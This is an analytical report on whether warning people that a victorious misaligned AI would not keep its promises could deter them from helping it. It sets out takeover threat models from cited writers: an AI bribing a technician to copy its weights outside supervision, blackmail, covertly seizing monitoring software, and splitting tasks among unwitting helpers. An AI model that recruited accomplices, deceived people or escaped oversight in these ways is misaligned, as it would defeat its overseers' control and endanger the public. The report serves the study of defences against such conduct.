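# Warning people that a victorious AI would not reward its human helpers

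## Who might help a hostile AI for a reward, and what would the warning tell them?

Several writers on AI risk have argued that an AI trying to seize power would look for human accomplices and could recruit some by promising them a share of what it gained. One defence could be to warn people in advance that this promise is worthless, because nothing would force the AI to keep it after winning. Whether the warning is true and whether it would stop anyone are separate questions, but both depend on who the accomplices would be and exactly what they would be told.

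Suppose a technician at a data centre can enter the server halls and change who has access to which machines. An AI system running there sends him a private message asking him to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a computer outside the building, where the copy could run without supervision. It offers no payment now but promises that he will be wealthy and his family will be safe after AI takes power. The technician does not believe that machines ought to rule, nobody has threatened him, and he understands what the request means. He is wondering whether the offer is good. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, list bribery with future rewards as one way an AI might work on a company's staff, and they think that a small fraction of ambitious employees might accept.

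The AI in this story is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and the public did not intend and would reject. "The change" is AI victory, the term used in the following sections for the point after which humans can no longer stop, punish or bargain with the AI. The technician is due to be paid only after that point, when he has already done his part and cannot undo it.

### Why an AI would need people before it wins

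An AI able to overthrow governments might still need a human technician. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He assumed AIs with roughly human abilities, whose strength would lie in their numbers. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. By "defeat" he meant that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

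Those copies would be vulnerable because they run on servers, many of them in a few large sites that people could attack or switch off if they realised what was happening. So the AIs would want what Karnofsky called an "AI headquarters", property they controlled where they could safely run servers, do research and build equipment. They could give a human ally valuable inventions or instructions for making money, and the ally could then rent servers and buy land for them in his own name. Because the property would officially belong to a person, the authorities would find it hard to notice the danger or respond to it. Karnofsky wrote that the AIs could recruit such allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, and "genuine promises" that the AIs would probably end up in charge and would then treat their friends better.

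The word "genuine" deserves notice. In this early statement of the idea, the AI might mean what it promises.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long studied how advanced AI might change the world, gave more detail in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. (In his essay, Karnofsky thanks Shulman for discussion, so the two accounts are not independent.) Shulman said that an AI would at first have enormous intellectual resources and very little physical force, and would favour moves that take knowledge more than equipment. It could steal money online, for example. When Patel objected that somebody still has to go to a bank and open the account, Shulman answered that an AI could contact people electronically and hire them, including criminals, under false pretences.

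He also described how an AI might bargain with whole countries. Countries that had fallen behind in AI might trade a great deal for access to the best systems. An AI that had escaped its developers could offer such a country technology in return for buildings, labour and server farms that the AI would control. Shulman granted that there would be "trust issues", but he thought the AI could ease them by handing over some things whose benefits the country could check at once, and by pointing out that a rival might take the deal if the country refused. Patel doubted that any government would be so foolish. Shulman replied that the AI would have plenty of arguments, among them that giving its partners a better deal afterwards "wouldn't be that costly". Elsewhere in the interview, while discussing threats, he said that an AI's promises of good treatment might or might not be true and that people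 would find it hard to know which.

His historical comparison was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire. The Spaniards were too few to win by numbers, but groups with grievances against Aztec rule joined them and made up the overwhelming majority of the forces that defeated the empire. Afterwards, these allies gradually fell under Spanish rule too.

Shulman also described a takeover in which the AI recruits nobody. AIs secretly take control of the software meant to supervise them, while governments and companies, believing all is well, keep building automated factories and armies. The takeover happens when the army disobeys an order, and the people who built it have helped without knowing. An AI would need knowing accomplices mainly if it had to act earlier. Shulman said it might have to, because people could discover it while it waited or newer AIs could replace it. He added that an AI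 able to strengthen its allies would need fewer of them. The warning therefore matters most in the limited period when an AI is capable enough to make offers but still needs the people who accept them. Even then, it may need very few.

### Four kinds of helper

These scenarios mix together people with quite different reasons for helping, and a message about unpaid rewards would strike each of them differently.

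The technician is an opportunistic helper, someone who knowingly helps a misaligned AI for personal gain. A head of government who trades land and electricity for a technological lead is in much the same position, but stands to gain more.

Some people might help a hostile AI because they think it ought to win, or at least go free. Shulman imagined an AI asking why it should obey officials it had no part in electing, and some listeners would find that a fair question. Others might help out of attachment to a system that has been their companion for years. These people aren't helping for a reward, so a warning that they won't get one gives them little reason to stop.

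Coerced helpers act to avoid harm, so doubting that they would be rewarded does not weaken the threat against them. They do rely on a promise of a sort, that the blackmailer will stop. Karnofsky mentioned threats against political leaders and the chief executives of AI companies, and Shulman pointed out that an AI that had broken into enough computers could know where a particular leader was at a given time.

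The warning would not deter people who help an AI unwittingly. Patel suggested that an AI might pose as a criminal gang looking for somewhere to put its servers. The man who rents the supposed gang a warehouse may be as greedy as the technician, but he would not think a warning about AIs applied to him, because he believes his client is human. The same goes for someone who takes an odd job from an AI agent on an online marketplace and never learns what the job was for.

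The warning addresses only the opportunistic helper, but some people will not fit a single description. An engineer may half believe in the AI's cause and also want the money, or an unwitting contractor may begin to suspect the truth and carry on because the terms are good. For such people, the warning can weaken one motive without affecting the other. It is unknown how many would-be helpers act mainly for reward, and neither Karnofsky nor Shulman offered an estimate.

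### When a promise is credible

The technician faces an old problem in the study of bargaining. He must act before the other side rewards him, so he needs some reason to think that it will. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of the risks that arise when AI systems interact with one another and with people, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) say that an actor makes a commitment when it binds itself to a course of action so that going back on it would be impossible or would leave the actor much worse off. They call a commitment credible when others believe that the actor will follow through.

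A stricter sense of "credible" is more useful here, because that definition, taken literally, requires only that the audience believe the promise, and audiences can be wrong. In the stricter sense, a promise is credible if the other side has good reason to believe it, because the promiser could not break it, would lose something by breaking it, or would act against its own aims by doing so. A smooth talker can persuade the technician without making a promise that is credible in this sense.

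Each of the three grounds has familiar examples. For near impossibility, Hammond and colleagues cite Dead Hand, a Soviet system that automated a nuclear launch in case the leadership was incapacitated, so that people would have little power to call off retaliation. Cost is the usual ground in business, where courts enforce contracts and cheats lose customers. It matters among criminals too, and Hammond and colleagues observe that ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until he pays, works better when the hacker can credibly commit to unlocking them. Victims would soon stop paying a gang that took the money and left their files locked. Aims are the ground when a parent promises a child a birthday present, because the parent wants to give it and needs no court to enforce the promise.

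The technician can use very little of this. He cannot sue over a contract to betray his employer, and an AI victory would, by definition, leave no human court or rival able to punish the AI for cheating him. He also has no practical way to check that the AI has irreversibly bound itself to keep its word. He would have to rely on the AI's own aims, and the dispute over whether the warning is true is mainly about whether those aims would lead the AI to reward him.

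### Three strengths of the warning

"The AI will not reward you" can stand for at least three different claims, and they need different amounts of evidence.

The mildest warning is "you cannot be sure of payment". It assumes only that the technician cannot reliably tell a sincere offer from a false one. Someone who agrees with Karnofsky that an AI's promises might be genuine can still accept it, and Shulman came close to stating it himself. But it may not deter people, since they buy lottery tickets knowing that they cannot be sure of payment, and the AI can always offer a larger sum.

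"You will not be paid" is a prediction about how the AI would behave. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend a similar prediction in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence would not value keeping promises for its own sake and would have no practical reason to keep its word to people who could no longer punish it. Shulman's remark suggests, however, that a very weak reason to reward helpers might be enough if lavishly rewarding a few thousand of them would be trivial for an AI that controlled the planet's industry. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the AI would not give up even small quantities of resources to keep a promise.

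The boldest version of the warning is "you will fare worse than those who refused". It compares helpers with bystanders, who neither helped the AI nor were promised anything. If an AI broke every promise and then killed everyone, the second claim would be true but this one would be false, because helpers and bystanders would have met the same fate. To defend the boldest version, a campaigner would have to explain why the AI would single out its former helpers, perhaps because they know its methods or have shown that they will change sides. Nothing in Karnofsky or Shulman supports it. In Shulman's telling, the Spaniards broke their bargain with their allies but subjugated them like everybody else, without any special punishment. In another of his scenarios, the AI visibly spares those who surrender while others die, so surrendering improves people's chances of survival.

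If the technician believes the mild claim, he has reason to discount the reward. If he believes the middle claim, he would expect no reward and would be risking prison for nothing. The boldest claim, which has the least support, is the only one that would also give him reason to fear the AI itself.

### Whether anyone has proposed such a campaign

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for using any of these claims as a deterrent, though someone may well have suggested it in passing in a talk or an online comment. So there is no draft message to examine, and no known trial of one.

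In the argument closest to this warning, Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether humanity could let a young AI grow into a superintelligence in exchange for a significant fraction of the universe's resources, and they advise against the deal. One of their examples is a laboratory tempted to bargain with its own AI because a reckless competitor is two months from building another. They do not discuss what a single employee would do if the AI approached him privately. Much of their reasoning applies to him too, since he has less power than humanity as a whole to hold an AI to its word. But he would also ask for far less than humanity, settling for a large house and a guarantee.

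A livelier debate concerns offers in the opposite direction, from people to AIs. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes the case for giving misaligned AIs money, or computing power to use on tasks they prefer, in return for work that people can verify. In those deals, humans make the promise and need the AI to believe it.

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models a choice closer to the technician's, although no AI in the model makes anyone an offer. One movement tries to stop AI from replacing human workers, and an opposing movement tries to let it. Members of each decide whether to make a sacrifice now for greater unity, which may benefit them in every later period if their side wins. That benefit can be negative, for a member whom his own side's victory would harm, and members can be mistaken about the numbers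 on which their choice depends. Park and Tegmark list "collaborationism" among the causes of disunity, along with short-sightedness, naivety, defeatism and complacency. One remedy they draw from the model is for people whose livelihoods AI already threatens to convince those who still feel safe that their own interests are in danger too. The warning would be a similar attempt to convince a person who expects to profit.

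## Is it true that a victorious AI would not reward its helpers?

The claim that a victorious AI would not reward its helpers is a prediction about a kind of mind nobody has encountered. If a campaign states it more firmly than the arguments allow, the technician may notice the weakness and ignore the sound parts too. So we should work out how much of the prediction the arguments support.

The fullest case that a victorious AI would not reward its helpers is in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, although Yudkowsky and Soares were writing about bargains made by humanity rather than by a single employee.

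### Would an AI have a sense of honour?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would feel anything like the shame that stops a person from keeping money a friend lent him without a contract. Their reason is how human honour evolved. A reputation for keeping promises is valuable among people who deal with one another repeatedly, but the benefit arrives late, and natural selection does not easily produce genes that make a person honest only when his reputation is at stake. A general distaste for lying and cheating was easier to evolve. That is why people sometimes keep a promise they could break without consequence, and why a few have even chosen to die rather than act dishonourably.

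On this account, honour is a shortcut that evolution happened to take. AI developers instead use gradient descent, which adjusts a model's weights in small steps to improve its score. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason to expect gradient descent to find the same shortcut. A capable AI would still understand the value of a good reputation, and would keep its promises for as long as that reputation was useful to it.

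Developers could try to train an AI to keep deals. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that any preference this produced would differ slightly from the intended one, and that a superintelligence would satisfy it in a strange way that didn't benefit people. They compare this with ice cream, which people love although it does nothing for their reproductive success.

This is the least certain part of their case, because it rests on a general view of how training works and nobody can yet observe what a superintelligence wants. They say only that an AI "probably" won't value promise-keeping, and they concede that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if trained to talk like honourable people. But they regard that manner as a mask and expect it to fail as the AI grows more capable. In their view, the mature AI is best thought of as a different person from the young one, and most adults don't feel bound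 by promises they made at age four.

If that is right, researchers can learn little about how a victorious AI would behave from experiments on today's language models. They can have models play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, and count how often they desert a weaker partner. But a model's loyalty in the game is weak evidence, because its developers can still retrain it or switch it off, and it gains nothing lasting by winning. Betrayal is hardly better evidence, since the game rewards it and the model may simply be playing well.

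### When nobody can retaliate

An AI without honour might still keep its word for practical reasons. People who deal with each other repeatedly can punish a cheat the next time they meet. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a strategy called tit for tat, in which a player cooperates at first and then copies whatever the other player did last. The strategy does very well against many kinds of opponent, but it depends on there being a next round. If both players know that the game has exactly ten rounds, either can cheat in the tenth without being punished. An AI that had won would be in the same position, because its helpers could no longer punish it for breaking its word.

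The philosopher Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, reaches a similar conclusion using a model from the study of war. Two sides must divide a stock of resources, either by agreement or by fighting a war that destroys some of it. If one side has a 50% chance of winning, and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, then fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8, or 40% of the total, to that side, and it should prefer any settlement that gives it more. If that side is an AI whose chance of winning later rises to 90%, fighting becomes worth 72% to it, so it has reason to reopen a settlement that gave it half. The humans can foresee this, so they have little reason to trust the original terms.

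Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. He thinks such models don't apply to far stronger systems, just as they don't apply to a person stepping on an anthill, because the stronger side would lose almost nothing by fighting. The technician can take no comfort from this limit, because although his employer might have some power to resist an AI of human ability, he himself would have none against a victor.

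Goldstein also points out that a bargain can itself change the balance of power. Two countries will struggle to agree on who should hold strategic high ground, because whoever gets it can demand more afterwards. He thinks a bargain over whether people may switch an AI off would have the same difficulty. The technician's bargain would have it too, because the AI wants to escape supervision, and once he has copied its weights to the outside computer, it has less to fear from him and everyone else.

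A helper could try to keep some leverage over the AI, for instance by leaving a confession with a lawyer to publish if the AI doesn't reward him. But the confession protects him only while its readers can still act against the AI, and his reward is due once they no longer can.

### The used-car problem

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people bargaining with an AI could not tell whether it was sincere, lying, or honestly mistaken about what it would do later. Their objection applies even if the AI is sincere and has found some way to bind its future self.

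They compare the helper's position to that of someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing. The salesman wants $8,000 and swears that the car runs. The buyer should pay only if he is more than 80% sure that it does, and the salesman's assurances don't help him, because a dishonest salesman would say the same. A clever salesman can also see which customers know nothing about engines and will sell them the broken cars. An AI might likewise keep its deals with partners who could detect cheating and break its deals with everyone else.

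The comparison has some basis in mathematics. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied programs that could read each other's source code before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. Their program FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if their programmers wrote them in different programming languages. So a promise can hold without any threat of later punishment if each party can inspect how the other makes decisions.

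People cannot inspect an AI in this way. The AI could offer them tools for examining its weights, but they could not tell whether the tools worked. It could design safeguards, but an AI clever enough to design a strong safeguard could probably leave itself a way around it. Showing that the present AI was sincere would not be enough, because keeping its promise would be up to the superintelligence it became. Even a laboratory full of experts would face all these difficulties, and the technician is on his own and may have only a private message to go on.

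Alone, the used-car argument supports the mild warning, "you cannot be sure of payment", because a buyer who can't tell good cars from bad ones hasn't learned that the car in front of him is bad. It supports the stronger warning, that the AI would not pay, only if the AI also has no motive of its own for paying. An AI that doesn't care about keeping its word might still become trustworthy to win better deals, but it gains nothing by doing so if potential helpers can't tell that it has.

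### A model of what a victor would leave to people

The same conclusion can be put more exactly. In a model from Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, humanity and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI turns its share into whatever it values, and may need human help to do so. Mohseni writes θ for its independence. At θ = 0 it can produce nothing without people, and at θ = 1 it produces just as much without them. The damage that people could do to the AI if bargaining failed is γ, measured as a fraction of what it could produce at its best. Finally, x_h is the share of resources that people need in order to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that cares nothing for people will accept a division that leaves them better off than before only if

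x_h < (1 − θ) + γ.

Suppose people need 5% of the resources. An AI that would lose 10% of its output without them could gain by leaving them that much, but an AI that would lose only 1% and faced no threat of attack would lose by doing so. When θ reaches 1 and γ falls to 0, the right-hand side is zero, and anything the AI leaves to people is a loss to it.

If an AI wins, γ is zero or close to it, since people can no longer punish the AI, but θ need not be 1. The AI might still rely on human engineers to run the power stations, which would give it good reason to keep them fed. But it would be paying them for work they were still doing, whereas the technician did his favour before the victory, and the AI's need for electricity gives it no reason to pay him for that. Even if he could run a power station, he might not get much for it. Mohseni finds that when the AI can buy the same input from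 any of several identical groups, they underbid one another until each receives no more than it would have had without a deal.

The model also allows the AI to care about people. It gives human welfare a weight α, between 0 and 1, and the AI's own goal the remaining weight. If the AI is fully independent, people can be better off than before only if α is at least

κx_h / (κx_h + b_H),

where κ is what the AI can produce from one unit of resources and b_H is human welfare before AI, about 0.63 in the version that Mohseni uses for calculations. If κx_h is 1, α must be at least 0.61. If κx_h is 100, it must be above 0.99. Mohseni warns that such figures depend on the units in which one measures the two payoffs. In any fixed units, though, an AI that can do more with its resources has to care more about people before it will part with them.

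Mohseni acknowledges that several of the model's premises are assumptions, including that AIs will become more independent as they grow more capable and that the harm people can do to them will shrink relative to what they produce. The claim that an AI would have to care almost perfectly about people also requires its goals to be insatiable, so that it always has a valuable use for more resources. If it could have enough, moderate care might suffice. And if it could get everything it wanted without taking what people have, they would keep it. Someone who doubts that an AI would want everything and care for nobody can therefore reject the model's forecast without disputing its algebra.

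### Payment might cost the AI very little

Shulman's remark that rewarding partners "wouldn't be that costly" is the most natural reason to doubt the warning. By Yudkowsky and Soares's reasoning, the technician shouldn't expect even a house from an AI that could lie instead. That follows if the AI is completely indifferent to people and promises, because the reward would use up resources and gain it nothing. If it cares slightly, it may still give a reward that takes few of its resources. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the AI would care slightly or not at all, and nobody knows how to measure that in a system that doesn't exist yet.

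What the AI cares about also matters. Suppose it cares a little about people in general. A house for the technician would take few resources, but it would also add very little to human welfare, and a house for his neighbour, who refused to help, would add just as much. An AI with this motive has reason to house both or neither. The algebra above gives the same result. If the AI weighs everyone's welfare equally, providing for one person instead of all humanity divides the resources needed and the benefit by the same number, so the AI would have to care just as much as before to do it. If anything, luxuries for the few who helped would be a poor use of resources that could supply many others with necessities.

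Mild benevolence offers some hope to humanity but gives the helper no advantage over a bystander. To be better off for having helped, he needs the AI to care about something that concerns him in particular, such as keeping its word or showing gratitude. This is a narrower hope, but not an absurd one. AI companies train their models on human writing, much of which praises loyalty and condemns treachery, and some trace of that might survive. If it did, the AI would be more likely to reward the helper because doing so would take so little of what it had.

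This possibility is compatible with another of Mohseni's results. If AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, those that give some away will lose ground to those that give nothing, unless something penalises the ones that give nothing by at least as much as the others give. This is a serious threat to an AI that leaves a tenth of everything to humanity. But an AI that gave a billionth of its resources to its past helpers would be at a disadvantage of only one part in a billion, and an equally small penalty on its rivals would cancel that out.

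People who argue about AI risk online have imagined aliens who rule over humanity and are building an AI whose values neither species shares. Some say that in the humans' place they would side with the AI, because it might well give them something in return, whereas they would expect nothing from the aliens even if individual aliens meant well. Others answer that a ruthless AI would also make attractive promises while it was weak. Another objection is that if such promises were reliable, people and AIs could trade openly under ordinary law, and the AI would not need to seize power to reward its helpers.

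The story suggests that thoughtful people who know the arguments would take the offer in some circumstances, so a campaign shouldn't claim that only a fool would. But the humans in the story are oppressed and can hope for little from their rulers, whereas the technician has a salary and legal protection.

### Can self-interest protect people after an AI victory?

The economist Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is hopeful for a different reason. He assumes that the AI gives human welfare no weight and argues that it could still gain by not taking everything. If several AIs ruled different territories and people could move between them, an AI that robbed its subjects would drive them away and lose what they might have produced. If a single AI ruled and nobody could escape, it would still take only part of what people made each year if it was patient, like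 a dictator who expects to rule for decades, and leave them enough to make more.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has no long-term stake in humanity. Even this AI can't steal goods that don't exist yet. If people threaten to produce only what they need to survive, it has to pay them in advance for anything more. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if the AI is short-sighted and people have no way to punish it and nowhere to flee.

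According to Mohseni, competition between AIs can raise the human share, but never above 1 − θ, the part of an AI's output that depends on people. That limit falls to zero once machines can do all the work. Thompson's argument is therefore strongest when a victorious AI still needs a human economy.

Even then, the incentives that Thompson describes do little for an opportunistic helper. They protect a farmer because he will produce next year's harvest, and they protect him whether or not he helped the AI to win. A helper who has already done his one service has nothing left to withhold. He would be a subject like any other, and the AI could take whatever it chose from him.

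### What human victors have done

People have often won power with the help of others, and their record of rewarding those helpers is mixed. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of European colonists who made treaties with Native American tribes, then drove them off the land once they could no longer resist. They add in a footnote that the Europeans mostly kept the deal in some other cases, and that some of those tribes still exist.

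They also mention Mir Jafar, who commanded the forces of Bengal in the eighteenth century. The British East India Company offered to back him in becoming Nawab, the ruler of the province. He did become Nawab, but the Company soon ruled Bengal in practice. It is hard to say whether this counts as a broken promise, since he got the title but lost the power that made it worth having. The Spaniards' allies in Mexico also got the victory they wanted and later lost their independence. An AI could cheat the technician in the same way, by paying him a fortune in a currency that no longer bought anything.

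Yudkowsky and Soares grant that many rulers generously rewarded their supporters, including foreign ones. Human victors therefore don't always turn on their helpers.

Such generosity is weak evidence that a victorious AI would reward its helpers. Some of those rulers may have felt honour or gratitude, which an AI may lack. Most of them also kept needing help after they won. A new king needs more soldiers later, and they will have noticed how he treated the men who put him on the throne. A victorious AI that can build its own workers and soldiers doesn't need to attract human recruits, so it lacks this reason to reward its helpers.

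The broken treaties show that people who are capable of honour will break a promise when keeping it requires a large sacrifice and breaking it is safe. The colonists wanted the land they had promised to leave alone. The treaties don't show whether the colonists would also have cheated the tribes of something the colonists had no use for. That is the question that matters to a technician who has asked for a house, since the AI may have no use for one.

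### The strongest claim that is still honest

The best-supported claim a campaigner could make is that nobody could force a victorious AI to reward its helpers. This follows from what an AI victory is, regardless of what AIs want. "Nobody" has to mean no person, court or government that the helper could turn to, because if several AIs shared power after the victory, one might conceivably hold another to its word.

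The claim that helpers can't check whether the AI means to reward them is nearly as secure. It would become false if researchers learned to read an AI's intentions and predict what it would want once it became far more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is possible in principle but well beyond what anyone can do now.

The claim that a victorious AI would not reward its helpers is a reasonable forecast if the AI is indifferent to people and to its own promises, but it is doubtful if the AI cares even slightly about keeping its word. A campaigner can honestly say that some researchers expect this outcome and explain why, but can't present it as established. Campaigners should also not claim that an AI would treat its helpers worse than bystanders, since none of these arguments supports that.

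One could therefore tell the technician, without exaggeration, "Once the AI has won, no one you could turn to can make it keep its promise. You cannot check whether it intends to, and an AI that planned to cheat you would make the same promise."

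## How much must a would-be helper doubt the promise before refusing?

The technician only has to think payment too unlikely to justify the risk to turn the AI down, even if he isn't convinced that it would cheat him. How unlikely payment must be depends on the size of the reward, the punishment he would face if humans won and, above all, which side he expects to win.

### The terms of the choice

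A small model makes this more precise. It is this report's own, its numbers are invented, and it describes a person who cares only about himself. It has six quantities:

- q is the chance, in his own estimate, that the AI wins.
- k is the chance that the AI, having won, keeps its promise to him.
- V is what the reward is worth to him, over and above a bystander's lot after an AI victory.
- B is the extra harm he suffers, compared with a bystander, if the AI betrays him.
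- F is the punishment he expects if humans win. A penalty of 40 with an even chance of getting caught counts as 20.
- s is the upfront payment, which he keeps whoever wins.

If he refuses, he is a bystander, and the model counts that as zero. If he helps, he has s for certain. With probability q the AI wins, and he then gains V if it keeps its word and loses B if it doesn't. With probability 1 − q humans win, and he loses F. So he helps if

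s + q[kV − (1 − k)B] − (1 − q)F > 0.

Solving for k gives the break-even belief:

k* = [(1 − q)F + qB − s] / [q(V + B)].

A would-be helper helps if his estimate of the AI's reliability, k, is above the threshold k*, and refuses if it is below. The warning changes his choice only if it moves k across that threshold.

Economists have long studied rewards that arrive only if a challenger wins. Apolte (2015), in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, models people deciding whether to turn against a dictator. Those who hope for a post in the new government gain only if the dictator falls, and he can punish them only if he survives. But in Apolte's model the new rulers always reward their supporters, so the formula has no term like k.

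*Safety Cases* (2024), which proposes how developers could justify the safety of advanced AI, applies a similar inequality to the AI itself, which behaves well if the expected value of misbehaving is too low. By analogy with crime prevention, it lists four ways to achieve this: make a crime-free life more appealing, make crimes harder to get away with, punish them more severely, or lower the payout from succeeding. The warning is meant to work in the last of these ways, by lowering the payout that a human accomplice expects.

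### Why the warning weakens as the AI's chances improve

The second column of the table gives the break-even belief when the reward is worth 100, the expected punishment is 20, and the AI pays nothing upfront and does no extra harm to a helper it betrays. The other two columns each change one of these values.

| Chance that the AI wins (q) | k* with s = 0, B = 0 | k* with s = 10, B = 0 | k* with s = 0, B = 50 |
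|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | below 0 | 0.35 |

If the technician gives the AI a 20% chance of winning, he needs to be more than 80% sure that it will keep its promise before he will help. If he gives it less than about 17%, he would refuse even a promise he trusted completely. At even odds, 20% confidence in the promise is enough. If he gives the AI a 90% chance of winning, he needs to be only slightly more than 2% confident. The required confidence falls so steeply because a higher chance of the AI winning makes the punishment less likely and the reward more likely.

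This matters for the choice between the milder versions of the warning. Someone who accepts that he can't be sure of payment might put the chance of it at 50% (k = 0.5). That is enough to deter him if he thinks the AI has less than about a 29% chance of winning. Above that, the campaigner has to persuade him that payment is unlikely, and if he puts the AI's chance of winning at 90% (q = 0.9), that the chance of payment is below one in 45. The arguments about whether a victorious AI would pay don't support that much confidence.

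q is only the technician's estimate of the AI's chance of winning. An AI that really had a 90% chance would hardly need him, but a weak AI gets the same benefit if it convinces him that it is about to win, and he may have little to check its claim against. The AI can therefore recruit him by defending its honesty or by exaggerating its strength, and the warning only counters the first.

Harsher sentences don't deter the technician much when q is high. At q = 0.9, doubling the expected punishment to 40 raises the break-even belief only from about 0.02 to 0.04, because he thinks there will probably be no court left to sentence him.

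### Cash now and harm later

With an upfront payment of 10 and even odds, k* falls to zero. The technician's expected loss from punishment is half of 20, or 10, which the payment exactly covers. A technician certain of betrayal would therefore break even, and any chance of a reward, or slightly more cash, would make helping worthwhile. The warning can't deter him, because he could believe it fully and still take the job.

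Doubt about the promise stops mattering once the upfront payment exceeds (1 − q)F + qB. With no extra harm from betrayal, that threshold is 16 at q = 0.2, 10 at q = 0.5 and 2 at q = 0.9. Someone who is 90% sure the AI will win would therefore help for a fiftieth of the promised reward in cash, even if he expected to receive nothing more. In the model, he keeps the money if humans win. If they would confiscate it, the loss belongs in F, and the AI has to pay more. Present bias, the habit of weighing immediate gains much more heavily than later losses, would let the AI pay less.

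If a betrayed helper ends up 50 worse off than a bystander, the break-even belief at q = 0.9 rises from 0.02 to about 0.35. Even someone certain that the AI will win then needs to be more than a third sure of its honesty, since k* approaches B / (V + B) as q approaches 1. The risk of prison matters less as AI victory becomes more likely, but the risk of betrayal still matters because the AI can betray him only if it wins.

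Warning people that helpers will fare worse than bystanders would therefore deter far more of them than warning that helpers will go unpaid, but the first claim has the least evidence behind it. A campaigner could honestly say that such harm is possible. Suppose the technician concludes that a betrayal carries a one-in-ten chance of the extra harm, so B is 5. At q = 0.9, his break-even belief is then about 0.07, three times what it was without the harm but still very low.

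### When his own help tips the balance

So far q has been the same whether or not he helps. *Safety Cases* argues that most people would be hard to bribe, because they would risk their lives or basic freedoms by helping AI systems gain control. For a selfish person this is only partly right, because bystanders may also lose their lives and freedoms if the AI wins. Refusing protects him from that only to the extent that it makes an AI victory less likely.

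A better government benefits everyone, including people who stayed home during the uprising, and one ordinary person's participation hardly affects the result. A calculating citizen therefore looks mainly at his private rewards and risks. This is the free-rider problem, and Apolte traces its use in the study of dictatorship to Tullock's *The paradox of revolution* (1971). A person whom an AI asks to help cause a public disaster can reason the same way.

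To include this, let L be what a bystander loses if the AI wins instead of humans, and let Δ be the amount by which the technician's help raises the AI's chance of winning. His expected share of the damage is ΔL, and it adds to the top line of the formula:

k* = [(1 − q)F + qB + ΔL − s] / [q(V + B)],

where q is now the AI's chance with his help. Take L = 1,000, with no upfront payment and no extra harm. If his help brings the AI's chance up to 50% and accounts for one percentage point of that, k* doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. If it accounts for ten points, k* is 2.2, and since no probability exceeds 1, he would refuse even a promise he fully trusted. If it accounts for a millionth, nothing noticeable changes.

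The only technician who can let the AI out of the building has a strong selfish reason to refuse, whereas the hundredth person to rent it a server has almost none. An AI could exploit this by splitting a job among many people, who could each tell themselves that their part made no difference.

There is very little evidence on how many people would agree to help a misaligned AI. *Safety Cases* reports an informal survey of thirty people, in which 17% said they would not report a misaligned AI that threatened to make them suffer later. Two of the thirty said they would break into a company's offices and help steal a thumb drive for a powerful misaligned AI. The sample is tiny, the questions were hypothetical, and the 17% were responding to a threat, not a bribe. Still, most people refusing doesn't help much if an AI needs only a few accomplices.

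### A promise of survival

Suppose the technician believes that the AI will kill nearly everyone after winning, and instead of a house it promises to spare him and his family. If he values that at 10,000, with F still at 20 and no other payments or harms, the break-even belief is 0.002, or one in 500, at even odds and about one in 4,500 at q = 0.9. Few people would be that sure of anything about an AI's intentions, so a warning about broken promises has almost no chance of working.

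If bystanders die, the threat of a worse fate for a betrayed helper also largely disappears, because the AI could hardly leave him worse off without torturing him. B is therefore close to zero in the same case where V is largest.

However, the promise is this valuable only if the AI would kill the people who refused and spare the ones who helped, because V measures the helper's advantage over a bystander. His help gains him nothing if the AI spares everybody or kills everybody. So a campaigner countering this offer might do better to ask why the AI would spare the technician and not his neighbour. But the doubt this raises will deter the technician only if it pushes his estimate below one in 500, which is hard for an argument to do.

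His influence on the outcome gives him a better reason to refuse. Suppose survival matters so much to him that he can ignore everything else. If he refuses, he dies with probability q₀, the AI's chance without him. If he helps, its chance rises to q₁, but he survives a fraction k of its victories. Helping improves his odds only if

k > (q₁ − q₀) / q₁.

If his help would raise the AI's chance from 40% to 50%, he needs to be more than 20% sure that it will spare him. If his help would add only a hundredth of a percentage point, bringing the total to 50%, he needs to think only that the chance of being spared is more than one in 5,000. The promise is thus most tempting to people whose help hardly matters, and much less tempting to the few who could decide the outcome, provided they realise they could.

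### How one refusal can lead to others

The AI's chance of winning depends partly on how many people help it, so each person's decision affects what the next person should expect. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) introduced the standard way to study such chains of decisions. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before he thinks the benefits of joining them outweigh the drawbacks.

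Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and there is one person at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window unprompted, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, then the person with a threshold of 2, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the crowd is almost identical, but the riot ends with one rioter because nobody is willing to be the second.

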